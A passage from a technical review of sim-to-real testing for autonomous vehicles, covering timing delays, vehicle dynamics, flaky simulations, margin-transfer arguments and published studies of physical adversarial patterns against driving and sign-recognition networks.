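| Zhang and colleagues | Different steering after translation | The network's output on the original photograph |
| Attaoui and colleagues | Low overlap with the labelled cars | The simulator's labels |
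| Baresi and colleagues | Leaving the lane, a collision or running a red light | The simulator's record of the drive |

None of the three replayed its failures on a real vehicle. *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (2022) comes closer because it compared a lane-keeping system's driving on translated CARLA images with driving in reality. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022), a survey, describes a 1:5-scale truck that drove on real roads with a controller trained through image translation. The truck is evidence that translation can help a controller learn to drive, but it doesn't show that a failure on a translated image predicts a failure on the road.

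Inpainting failures would be a good place to start a physical check. They depend on the surroundings, not the road, so a team with a scale car could hang printed backdrops around the track without changing the track itself. Some backdrops should be ones that caused no failure in simulation.

### Turning real images into simulated ones

Some researchers translate real images instead, so that a network trained in a simulator receives familiar images on the road. Zhang and colleagues describe one such system, DU-drive, whose developers reasoned that many details in photographs are irrelevant to steering. *Autonomous Driving in Reality with Reinforcement Learning and Image Translation* (2018) uses the same labelling software to reduce real and simulated images to maps of categories such as road, so that both sets of maps share the software's errors. Its real-world test used about 45,000 recorded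 images with steering angles, so the network did not control a car.

In this arrangement, the translator becomes part of the controller. It has to run fast enough for a moving vehicle, and if it erases a real obstacle, the car may hit it. Testers would have to include the translator in every test, because a simulator that feeds ready-made labels straight to the driving network would never reveal such a mistake.

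## How timing and vehicle dynamics change a replayed test

Even with perfectly realistic images, a simulator can give the wrong result if the images reach the network too early or the simulated wheels respond too quickly. A real car moves between capturing an image and acting on it. The distance depends on the car's speed and on a series of delays, most of which an ordinary simulation leaves out.

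### From exposure to wheel movement

First the camera exposes its sensor and reads out the image. The image then travels to the computer, where it may wait for the neural network. The network computes a command (a step called inference), the command travels to the motors, and the wheels take time to respond.

Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, measured most of this chain on a miniature car that sends its images to a desktop computer over Wi-Fi. They synchronised the clocks of the camera, computer and motor controller and followed 528 images through the system.

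| Stage | Median (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | Maximum (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to computer | 27.4 | 30.6 | 44.1 |
| Decoding the image | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Waiting for the network | 13.0 | 26.3 | 74.8 |
| Inference | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Command to car | 3.4 | 65.6 | 234.6 |
| Motor controller | 7.4 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| **Whole chain** | **59.5** | **118.7** | **308.1** |

Inference made up only about 4% of the median delay, so a faster network would hardly have reduced it. The table doesn't fully include exposure and sensor readout. It also excludes everything after the motor signal, and the wheels needed about another half a second to reach 90% of a requested speed.

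Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern on a full-size electric van. One driving network, LTF, needed 0.06 seconds for inference, but inference started about 0.7 seconds after camera exposure, mostly because the software waited for the slowest of three cameras. Another network took 0.78 seconds per plan in the laboratory but 2.66 seconds on the van, even though both used the same model of graphics processor. Closing the van's display programs and one camera process cut the van's time to 1.21 seconds.

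The steering mechanism can be slower still. For *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had general-purpose AI models drive a Toyota Corolla around a cone course. The steering wheel typically took 1.9 seconds to complete 90% of a change when the car was rolling. It took 4.0 seconds from rest, because the power steering turned the wheel only once the car moved. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) estimates the actuation delay on a remotely driven vehicle at about 0.27 seconds, by subtracting the other delays from the total.

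### How a simulator hides the delay

Many simulators can stop their clock while the network computes. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) describes a driving system that needs 58 milliseconds per step in CARLA, which advances in steps of 50 milliseconds. The simulated car still gets a new command at every step, whereas a real car would often have to wait for one. Simulations can also leave out the camera's delay, which can be larger. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2026), a robot's feedback loop took 2 milliseconds in simulation and 71 on the hardware, including 62 for the camera.

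Testers can restore the delay by having the simulated car follow its previous command until the new one is due, as *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) proposes. *SWIFT* (2026) reports that one driving system tested this way in CARLA had a driving score of 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with 500 and 11.3 with 1,000.

The effect of a delay also depends on what the vehicle does while it waits. In CARLA tests by Huang and colleagues, the SimLingo network collided on 80 to 90% of routes when the car kept applying its last command after missing a 500-millisecond deadline. When they instead froze the camera images for up to 1 or 3 seconds but let the networks keep planning with the car's current speed and position, collision rates stayed near normal. A simulator therefore has to reproduce both the length of the delay and how the vehicle responds to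 a late command.

### How much delay the taxiing controller can tolerate

For the Stanford taxiing replica, the largest tolerable delay can be calculated. Katz and colleagues model the aircraft's motion as

dp/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = (v/L) tan φ,

where p is the offset from the centre line, θ the heading error, φ the steering angle, v the speed and L the wheelbase, which they set at 5 metres. For small angles in radians, sin θ ≈ θ and tan φ ≈ φ. The steering law from the taxiing section, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ with angles in degrees, becomes

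φ = −kp − 0.44θ, with k = 0.74 × π/180 = 0.0129 radians per metre.

Now suppose the steering angle swings back and forth at frequency ω. The swing changes the heading, the heading changes the offset, and the controller answers with a correction. The size of the correction relative to the original swing is

(v/L) · √((0.44ω)² + (kv)²) / ω².

The crossover frequency is the ω at which this ratio equals 1. With v = 5 m/s and L = 5 m, squaring gives

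ω⁴ − 0.194ω² − 0.00417 = 0, so ω = 0.46 radians per second.

The phase margin is the extra lag at this frequency that would make each correction reinforce the swing instead of opposing it:

arctan(0.44ω / kv) = arctan(0.203 / 0.0646) = 72°, or 1.26 radians.

A delay of τ seconds adds a phase lag of ωτ, so the delay margin is 1.26/0.46, or about 2.7 seconds. With a longer delay, the aircraft would weave from side to side more and more widely.

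At 15 m/s, the phase margin is still 72°, but the crossover frequency triples to 1.38 radians per second and the delay margin falls to 0.9 seconds. In the model, the crossover frequency is exactly proportional to speed, because writing ω as v times a constant removes v from the equation. At any speed, the controller can therefore tolerate a delay as long as the vehicle takes to travel about 13.7 metres.

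The wheelbase affects this time less than the units of the steering law do. The 5-metre wheelbase is a modelling value and the real aircraft's may differ, but a 4-metre wheelbase would still give 2.3 seconds at the lower speed. Reading the steering law in radians would give only 0.12 seconds.

Delays in other parts of the system can use up a margin of 2.7 seconds. In the earlier version of the replica by Julian and colleagues, the camera took one image per second, so each command was held for a second, which adds an average delay of about half a second. If the nose wheel also lagged by half a second, the aircraft would still have ample margin at 5 m/s but almost none at 15 m/s. A slow test on a real runway could therefore miss a timing failure that occurs at normal speed.

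### Delay and speed on real vehicles

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of delay by holding back LTF's finished plans while the van drove a 143-metre route at up to 4 m/s. The safety driver didn't know which setting was active.

| Added delay | Median age of the image behind the plan | Trips completed | Steering-wheel speed (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 s | 5 of 5 | 25°/s |
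| 0.5 s | 1.59 s | 3 of 3 | 27°/s |
| 1.0 s | 2.34 s | 3 of 3 | 40°/s |
| 2.0 s | 3.88 s | 0 of 2 | 80°/s |

With 2 seconds of added delay, the steering wheel swung further and further, up to 220 degrees, until the driver had to take over. If delay made no difference, the only two failures in 13 trips would both fall in this group one time in 78. But the van also received plans less often, every 1.09 seconds with 1 second of added delay compared with every 0.09 seconds with none. In the 2-second test, the controller was following an expired plan 44% of the time, so the failures can't be attributed to delay alone.

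Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023) tested the effects of speed and delay on a 1:10-scale Donkey Car in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*. The journal version, *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance of End-to-End Self-Driving*, gives the number of collisions in ten laps.

| Network | Driving slowly | Driving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on slow laps, one image | 0 | 10 |
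| Trained on slow laps, three images | 0 | 20 |
| Trained on fast laps, one image | 16 | 2 |
| Trained on fast laps, three images | 19 | 8 |

Networks trained on slow laps turned too late at high speed and hit the outer wall. Those trained on fast laps had learned to turn early, so they hit the inner wall at low speed. Slowing a vehicle for safety can therefore cause false alarms as well as hide failures.

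When the team raised the computing delay from 24 to 124 milliseconds, the car's fastest reliable lap slowed from 8.5 to 12.5 seconds. The longer delay again meant fewer commands per second. The team also trained networks to compensate for the delay by predicting the steering command a human would give slightly later. One network, trained to look 150 milliseconds ahead, drove 8.1-second laps with a 99-millisecond delay but couldn't complete a collision-free lap at any speed when the delay was 74 milliseconds or less. This network would probably fail in a simulator that waits for each command, although it works on the car it was designed for.

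Couto and colleagues injected delays of up to 300 milliseconds into their car's digital twin, and the simulated car never left the route. But it was moving at only 0.15 m/s, so it travelled less than 5 centimetres during the longest delay. They have not yet repeated the test on the physical car.

### Uneven delays and reversed rankings

Two systems with the same average delay can behave very differently. Suppose one always takes 100 milliseconds to respond to an image, while another takes 50 milliseconds for 95% of images and 1,050 milliseconds for the rest. At 50 km/h, the first car always travels 1.4 metres before acting, while the second usually travels 0.7 metres but sometimes 14.6 metres. The miniature car had gaps of up to 1.04 seconds between images, so a twin with a constant delay leaves out its most dangerous moments.

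Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that rare long delays often decide whether a racing car stays stable. They divide the reality gap into a physical part (tyres, track and motors), a "cyber" part (sensing and position estimates) and an execution part (computing and scheduling). These can combine, as when a late position estimate leads to a sharp correction that the tyres can't deliver. One result is a "performance flip", in which the controller that ranks first in simulation does worse than its rivals on the real car. The paper presents a framework and contains no new measurements.

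The van tests by Huang and colleagues reversed the benchmark's ranking, although the benchmark score comes from recorded drives rather than a closed-loop simulator.

| Network | Benchmark score | Delay from image to plan (95th percentile) | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 91.2 | 1.58 s | 0 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.4 | 1.20 s | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 90.3 | 1.01 s | 4 of 5 |
| LTF | 84.1 | 0.77 s | 5 of 5 |

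The number of trips each model completed corresponds to its delay, but delay probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In an earlier test on the same van, DriveVA drove on images that were typically 2.26 seconds old. LTF completed all three trips with slightly older images. LTF had three camera views while the others had one, and it failed both trips when the team blacked out its side views.

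### How the vehicle itself spoils a replay

Even if a simulator reproduces every delay, it can predict the wrong path for the car if its tyre grip is wrong. Grip limits the speed in a bend to √(μgr), where μ is the friction coefficient, g is gravitational acceleration and r is the bend's radius. With a radius of 20 metres, a car can reach 44 km/h if μ is 0.75 but only 25 km/h if it is 0.25. A simulator that used 0.75 for a road where μ is 0.25 would miss any failure that involves sliding between those speeds.

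Slopes mainly affect timing. A car that accelerates from rest at 1 m/s² on level ground covers 12.5 metres in five seconds. With the same driving force on a 3% uphill slope, it covers 8.8 metres. If a pedestrian starts walking on a timer, the car will therefore be at a different point on the road when the pedestrian crosses.

Battery charge has a similar effect on scale cars. Tampuu's team found that the speed at a given throttle setting changed as the battery drained and the motors heated up. The car had no speed sensor, so the operator kept adjusting the throttle to hold lap times steady. Replaying recorded throttle commands on another day could produce a different speed.

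Steering errors can be one-sided, as on the scale car that turned more tightly to the right than to the left. In the taxiing replica, if the nose wheel always points 1 degree to one side of the commanded angle, the aircraft runs straight only where the steering law cancels that degree, 1/0.74 = 1.35 metres from the centre line. An offset of 1.2 degrees would take the aircraft past Boeing's 1.5-metre limit even if the network's estimates were perfect.

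Engineers can easily underestimate a steering motor's lag if they test it on a bench. The Donkey Car's steering responded without noticeable delay when the car was off the ground, but lagged when it was driving.

### Fitting the simulator to recorded drives

Engineers can estimate these properties by system identification. They feed the commands from a real drive into the simulator and adjust its parameters λ to minimise

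Σ ‖y(t) − ŷ(t; λ)‖²,

where y(t) is the vehicle's recorded position and heading, and ŷ(t; λ) is the simulated one. A simple steering model has three parameters, a pure delay τ, a lag T and an offset b:

T · dδ/dt = u(t − τ) + b − δ(t),

where u is the commanded wheel angle and δ the actual one. Using the recorded commands keeps the network out of the fit. Otherwise, an error in image timing could end up disguised as sluggish steering.

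Ordinary logs already contain useful tests of how a vehicle responds. Couto and colleagues measured their car's speed response from logs of the operator switching on autonomous driving, which each time sent a sudden request to speed up from rest. In the steering model, the wheel reaches 90% of a sudden change after 2.3T, where T is the time constant, ignoring the pure delay. For the Corolla, T would be about 0.8 seconds when rolling and 1.7 seconds from rest, so a single average value would be wrong in both situations.

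Engineers can use a log to model only the vehicle behaviour that occurred during the drive. A log of straight driving, for example, contains almost no information about tyre grip. Engineers therefore need drives with bends in both directions and at several speeds, and should set some of them aside to check the fitted model. Maghsoumi and Fallah add that one calibration is not enough for racing, because grip changes with speed, temperature and the track surface.

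### Simulations that do not repeat

Even a well-fitted simulator may give different results when the same test is repeated. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between CARLA runs with the same starting conditions and sequence of events. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel as possible causes.

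A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail when nothing has changed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports flakiness rates of 1 to 5%, depending on the definition of failure. But according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky.

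Even a 5% rate of flaky tests can distort a search for rare failures. Suppose that out of 1,000 sets of conditions, 20 always fail and another 50 fail half the time. Running each once would produce about 45 failures, 25 of them flaky. If testers repeated each failure four times, only one or two of the flaky cases would fail every time. Those that passed at least once may still be worth investigating, because they could lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe driving, where a real car's results might vary too.

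*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests filtering out random variation by relying more on tests where two simulators agree.

To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, testers need 5 vehicle runs if it occurs in half of runs, 14 if it occurs in one out of five, and 29 if it occurs in one out of ten. Comparing the vehicle's failure rate with the simulated rate can take fewer runs if the simulated rate is well known. Suppose a case fails in 80% of several hundred simulations and the vehicle then drives it ten times. If the vehicle's true failure rate is also 80%, there is only a 3% chance of five or fewer failures. If its true rate is 40%, the chance is 83%. Ten runs would usually expose a difference that large, but not a difference between 80% and 70%.

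Real failures can be just as hard to repeat. A tester interviewed by Song and colleagues described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. None of the interviewees had an effective general solution to this problem.

### What a replay has to log and match

Song and colleagues recommend setting up logging and synchronisation before a test begins. Maghsoumi and Fallah want researchers to report the hardware, the update rates and the whole distribution of delays.

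| Log on the vehicle | Match in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Times of exposure, inference and command | The delays in their recorded order, and the rule for late commands |
| Commands, wheel angles and speeds | Steering offset and lag, throttle and brake response |
| Position, heading and speed at the start and at each trigger | The same starting state and triggers |
| Road surface, slope, tyres, load and battery voltage | Grip, resistance and available power |
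| Network version and other programs running | The same network, and delays measured under the same computer load |

The clocks need to agree closely, since an error of 10 milliseconds at 50 km/h shifts the car's position by 14 centimetres. The order of the delays also matters, because several long ones may occur together when a wireless link or computer is overloaded. Drawing each delay independently, even from the right distribution, would break up these groups and make the test too easy.

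If the real vehicle passes a test that failed in simulation, testers can enter the vehicle's recorded starting state and delays into the simulator and repeat the run several times. If the simulated vehicle now passes too, the original failure probably depended on the starting state or the timing. Testers could find out which by returning one at a time to its original simulated value and repeating the test.

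## Attacks designed on a computer and tried on real cameras

A replay can match every delay and steering lag and still not reproduce a simulated failure that depends on fine image detail. This is a particular problem with adversarial patterns, which are markings computed to make a neural network err. Such a pattern may work only if certain pixels have almost exactly the right values, and printing, distance and sensor noise can all change them. Shadows are less sensitive to detail because a shadow can mislead a network in many slightly different forms, so even a rough rendering may reveal the weakness.

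*DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists the obstacles to making an attack designed on a computer work on a real camera. A change too faint for people to notice may also be too faint for the camera to detect. Printers can't reproduce every colour. The attacker controls only the printed surface, while the background, viewing angle and light change as the car approaches.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) found in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that existing patterns fooled a detector only from a small range of distances, so a moving car would soon detect the object correctly. Later that year, three of the four researchers made physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, though they report in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that this took large changes to the image (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017).

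Designers now usually optimise a pattern over many simulated views instead of one image. If p is the pattern, v a randomly chosen view and f the network, they look for the p that maximises

E[error of f on v(p)],

where E is the average over distances, angles and lighting. The simulated views are themselves a model of the camera, so the attack has its own reality gap.

### Billboards beside the road

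Zhou and colleagues placed a 6-by-4-foot billboard beside a campus road and filmed it from a car. They used the recordings to create patterns meant to make a steering network, based on Nvidia's design, turn left or right. They then put the patterns on the billboard and filmed it again while driving at 20 mph. The table compares the average steering error they expected with the average they measured.

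| Light and direction | Expected | Measured | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 38% |
| Sunny, right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 77% |
| Dusk, left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 63% |
| Dusk, right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 32% |
| Cloudy, left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 50% |
| Cloudy, right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 56% |

Every pattern still pushed the steering in the intended direction, but lost between about a quarter and two-thirds of its strength.

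The error exceeded 19.8 degrees in 268 of 900 frames. The team considered an error that large dangerous because it would take a car a metre off course in a third of a second. That calculation assumes the car immediately travels in the wrong direction. If the angle is that of the steering wheel, as in one of the study's datasets, a typical car would stray only about 4 centimetres in that time and would need about 1.7 seconds to stray a metre. A person drove the car, so the test wasn't closed-loop and can't show whether the car would have recovered.

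### Patterns on the road surface

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, came closer to a complete test. They attacked the lane-centring function of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many cars. Their patterns looked like dirt on a repaired stretch of road. An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver needs to react.

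| Test | Real parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios based on recorded drives | Road images, with the pattern added digitally | 97.5 to 100% success |
| Miniature road at 1:12 scale | Printed pattern, camera and lighting | Steering command of 24.5° to the left (23.4° intended) |
| Closed-loop simulation | Driving software only | Collision from all 18 starting positions |
| Toyota Camry | Car, brakes and warning systems | 10 collisions in 10 runs |

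The miniature test is good evidence that a printed pattern can still change the steering when a real camera records it. The system steered 0.9 degrees to the right without the pattern, and its command stayed between 20 and 24 degrees to the left with the pattern at 12 light levels. However, the brightest level was 1,210 lux, only about 1% of direct sunlight, and the camera did not move.

In the Camry test, the team replaced the output of the lane-detection network with values from a simulated run instead of laying down a pattern, partly to avoid blocking a public road. The ten collisions therefore show what the car does once the network has been fooled, but they don't show whether a printed pattern would fool it. Automatic emergency braking never came on, and the collision warning sounded in only five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The obstacles were cardboard boxes, which these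 systems may detect less reliably than a car or a barrier.

The miniature pattern was also shorter than the simulated one, which was 70 metres long. At full scale it would have been 12 metres. In the recorded drives, 12-metre patterns succeeded only 66% of the time. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the whole attack on a moving car.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A car may still behave correctly even if a pattern fools its detector in most frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed altered stop signs from earlier studies and filmed them outdoors from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often four detectors missed the signs at each distance, then used those rates in a closed-loop simulator.

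Depending on the attack, the detectors missed between 5% and 71% of the altered signs on average. But at speeds where the simulated car always stopped for an ordinary sign, it also stopped for every altered one. The patterns worked mainly at long range, and the car only had to detect the sign before coming within braking distance of it, about 15 metres at 30 mph. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

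The 71% also overstates the attack's effect. That detector never found even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same distances, it would have missed 66% of unaltered signs, so the pattern added only about 5 percentage points to the miss rate.

The team then redesigned the attacks for the distances at which the car has to decide whether to brake. Across six combinations of attack and speed, the car ran the stop sign in 43 of 60 trials, compared with none before. The new signs, like the earlier ones, were printed and viewed through a real camera, so this is strong evidence that the earlier attacks failed largely because of their design.

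The original result of zero violations also depended on the car's settings. At 35 mph, gentler braking increases the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 metres, so the car has to detect the sign earlier. With gentler braking, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% or 50% of runs, depending on how long the software retained a sign after last detecting it.

### Tests on commercial cars

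The best evidence about real products comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The team designed patterns against publicly available networks, without special access to the cars' software, and tried them on four car models from leading brands. Every attack aimed to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign.

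The team tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and public network, with three runs each. Two combinations succeeded every time and the other 28 never did, an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for the same attacks transferred between research models. The figures are not directly comparable, because the commercial tests measured whether the car displayed the sign when it should have, while research papers usually count individual frames.

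That difference matters because many cars remember signs. In three of the four models, the system remembered a sign that had been visible for one second and then hidden for a minute, until the car passed its position. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability x at each of m independent moments, the chances are

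hiding: xᵐ, false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 0.8 and m = 5, a hiding attack succeeds 33% of the time and a false-sign attack more than 99.9% of the time. When the team applied this reasoning to printed attacks on research detectors, the success rates of three hiding attacks fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45%, and from 48% to 5%.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because both successful attacks hid a stop sign from a car that remembers signs, while the one car that didn't remember them resisted every attack. The commercial networks probably also differed from the public ones. The printed attacks fooled six other research networks in 39% of frames on average, which fell to 13% after allowing for memory, much closer to the commercial result.

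The tests may also have made hiding a sign harder than it would be in traffic. The cars drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave them 22 seconds to detect the sign over the last 50 metres, compared with less than 4 at 30 mph. For any one combination, three failed attacks in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, although the 84 failed runs together make a high overall rate very unlikely.

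Other attacks have had more success. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested posters that a detector mistakes for road signs. Outdoors, they fooled the detector in 83.3% of frames. A false stop sign worked in 85% of frames in sunshine but only 48% at night. Even the lower rate could be enough to fool a car that stores the signs it detects.

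### Attacks on current driving models

Recent studies have moved from attacking sign detectors to attacking networks that plan the car's whole path. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a vehicle driving ahead of the victim. The attacker watches how the victim responds and changes the pattern on the screen to lead it along a different route. In the CARLA simulator, the attack brought the victim to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes with SimLingo, and on the same number with TCP, a smaller network.

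This attack is harder to dismiss than a fixed sticker because the attacker can use the feedback to correct for a pattern that works less well than expected. In simulator tests on one route, however, it failed to lead the victim all the way in 3 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Two of the three had heavy rain, and the other had a reflection from the low sun.

The team also tried TCP on a physical Donkey Car, with a phone as the screen. In one room, the average steering angle was 20.5 degrees to the left with the "left" pattern and 13.1 degrees to the right with the "right" pattern. In a second room, the "right" pattern produced 10.0 degrees. Without a pattern, the car steered almost straight. By the paper's measure, the steering changed as intended 83% of the time in the first room and always in the second. These results show that the patterns can steer a real car, but the published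 runs lasted less than 20 seconds and the car had no route to follow, so they don't show that the patterns can take it to another destination.

Much of the other recent work stops before that stage. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that, in tests on recorded drives, a printable pattern made the planner DiffusionDrive come dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases, up from 4.9%. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares vision-language models in closed-loop tests in CARLA. The physical test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) used a phone to film a pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 km/h. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues that attacks need closed-loop tests on hardware, because fooling one component often doesn't change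 how the car drives.

### Do real cameras protect against attacks?

| Attack | Single images | Closed-loop simulation | Physical vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billboards, Zhou and colleagues | 268 of 900 frames above the limit | Not tested | Filmed from a car with a human driver |
| Road surface, Sato and colleagues | Printed miniature produced the intended steering | Collision from every starting position | 10 of 10 collisions, with the network's output replaced |
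| Hidden stop signs, Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 5 to 71% missed | No violations at first, 43 of 60 runs after redesign | Not tested |
| Hidden signs, Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 39% of frames on other research networks | Not tested | 2 of 30 combinations on commercial cars |
| Changing screen, Sun and colleagues | Not reported | 34 of 39 routes | Steered a scale car in two rooms |

In these five studies, no full-size car steered or braked itself in response to a physical pattern. The commercial cars displayed the signs they recognised, but a person drove them.

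The results partly support the view that physical conditions protect against attacks. The billboards lost much of their effect, and heavy rain could defeat even an attack that adapts. But the printed road pattern lost almost none of its effect in the miniature test, and the redesigned stop signs worked after printing. The rest of the driving system seems to offer more protection than the camera does, because it keeps a record of signs it has detected and only needs to detect them in time to brake. The system is also harder to attack when the attacker doesn't know the network. None of these protections is dependable, because an attacker can design for the braking distance, show a false sign instead of hiding a real one, or obtain the same software.

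The many failed attacks on commercial cars are therefore better evidence of the weakness of the attacks tried so far than of the cars' security. One of the two successful methods had worked less than 20% of the time when its inventors transferred it between research models, yet it fooled a commercial car in all three runs. A low success rate on research models therefore doesn't guarantee that a product is safe.

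Stocco and colleagues found that natural disturbances such as blur and brightness changes, when added digitally, caused more failures on the real Donkey Car than in simulation, while digital attacks caused fewer. The attack patterns were never printed, so printing and distance can't explain why they caused fewer failures. One possible reason is that the real camera's own noise and blur add to a natural disturbance but disrupt a carefully tuned attack pattern.

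If so, a simulator whose images are too clean will underestimate the danger of blur and poor light and overestimate the danger of attacks. The pattern isn't universal, since the largest steering error in the billboard study occurred at dusk. But when simulated attacks fail on the real car, testers shouldn't conclude that the simulator also overestimates the danger of driving at night.

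## What is needed to carry a guarantee from simulator to vehicle

A guarantee for a range of conditions holds on the real vehicle only if engineers can limit how far the vehicle departs from its simulation throughout that range and the simulated runs have enough safety margin to absorb the difference.

### The margin argument

In the pedestrian test at GoMentum, the safety margin was the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, minus 2.5 metres. Let s(t) be the simulated distance at time t and d(t) the real one, and suppose that they never differ by more than δ. If the real distance is smallest at time t*, then

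ρ_real = d(t*) − 2.5 ≥ s(t*) − δ − 2.5 ≥ ρ_sim − δ.

The last step holds because the simulated distance at t* can't be below its own minimum. So a simulated pass with a margin above δ is also a pass on the vehicle. By the same argument with the two runs swapped, a simulated failure with a margin below −δ is also a failure on the vehicle.

Engineers can calculate δ from separate bounds on each road user. If the real car stays within 0.5 metres of its simulated position and the pedestrian within 0.3 metres, the distance between them differs from the simulated distance by at most 0.8 metres.

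The argument also works for more complicated requirements. The margin is a minimum over time if a condition must always hold, and a maximum if it must hold eventually. Two conditions joined by "and" have the smaller of their two margins, and two joined by "or" have the larger. When every number in a list changes by at most δ, the smallest and largest also change by at most δ, so the combined margin does too. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to carry results from one system to another.

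### Allowing for shifts in time

Comparing the simulated and real positions at each instant makes a small delay look like a large error. A car that follows the simulated path exactly at 20 km/h, but half a second late, stays 2.8 metres behind its simulated position. The Skorokhod metric, which the GoMentum team used, allows for this by stretching or compressing the timeline of one recording before comparing positions.

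Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015) proved in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* that if two runs are within δ of each other under this metric and one meets a requirement, the other meets a looser version, with relaxed thresholds and time limits extended by up to 2δ. For example, if a simulated aircraft comes within 1.5 metres of the centre line within 10 seconds, and the real run is within a δ of 0.3 of the simulated one, the real aircraft comes within 1.8 metres of the line within 10.6 seconds.

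For the pedestrian test, the cost of a delay depends on how fast the pedestrian moves. Suppose the real car reaches each point of its path up to τ seconds early or late and up to e metres to one side, while the pedestrian moves identically in both runs at a speed of at most w. During the delay, the pedestrian moves at most wτ metres, so

ρ_real ≥ ρ_sim − e − wτ.

With a pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second, a half-second delay reduces the margin by at most half a metre. If the other road user is a car at 20 km/h, the same delay could reduce it by 2.8 metres.

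### No guarantee transfers from the track data

Fremont and colleagues measured Skorokhod distances of 5.05 to 10.88 between four track runs and their repeated simulations. The largest simulated margin among their seven tests was 3.45 metres, which is less than the smallest of these distances, so comparing margins with distances can't guarantee any of the passes.

The comparison is rough because the metric mixes metres and seconds. A distance of 5.05 allows the real car to be both 5.05 seconds late and 5.05 metres off its path. By the formula above, the margin could then shrink by as much as 10.1 metres. Deshmukh and colleagues note that users can weight time and position differently, which amounts to changing the units. Publishing e and τ separately would be more useful, because readers could then calculate how much margin might be lost for a particular pedestrian or car.

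Two of the four runs tested F1, which had already failed in simulation, so there was no simulated pass to carry over to the real car. In the second run of S1, the gap was 5.85, about twice the original simulated margin of 2.95 metres, but the real car still passed with a margin of 6.00 metres. When the gap exceeds the margin, the guarantee no longer holds, but the vehicle may still be safe.

A tester could get a tighter bound by measuring only how much the margin shrinks from simulation to reality, ρ_sim − ρ_real. The largest difference in the 23 track runs was 9.6 metres, but in that run the real margin was larger than the simulated one. The largest loss of margin was 3.9 metres, which is still too much to guarantee a pass.

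### How many real runs does it take to estimate δ?

No number of test drives can show that every future run will stay within δ, but enough of them can show, with a chosen level of confidence, that most runs will. If more than 1% of runs exceed δ, the chance that n independent runs all stay within it is less than 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 real runs without an exceedance show, with 95% confidence, that δ covers at least 99% of runs. Testers who plan to tolerate one exceedance need 473 runs, and those who plan to tolerate two need 628.

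Conformal prediction can give a bound from fewer runs. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the method. Testers measure the gap in K real runs, sort the results and take the p-th smallest as δ, where

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

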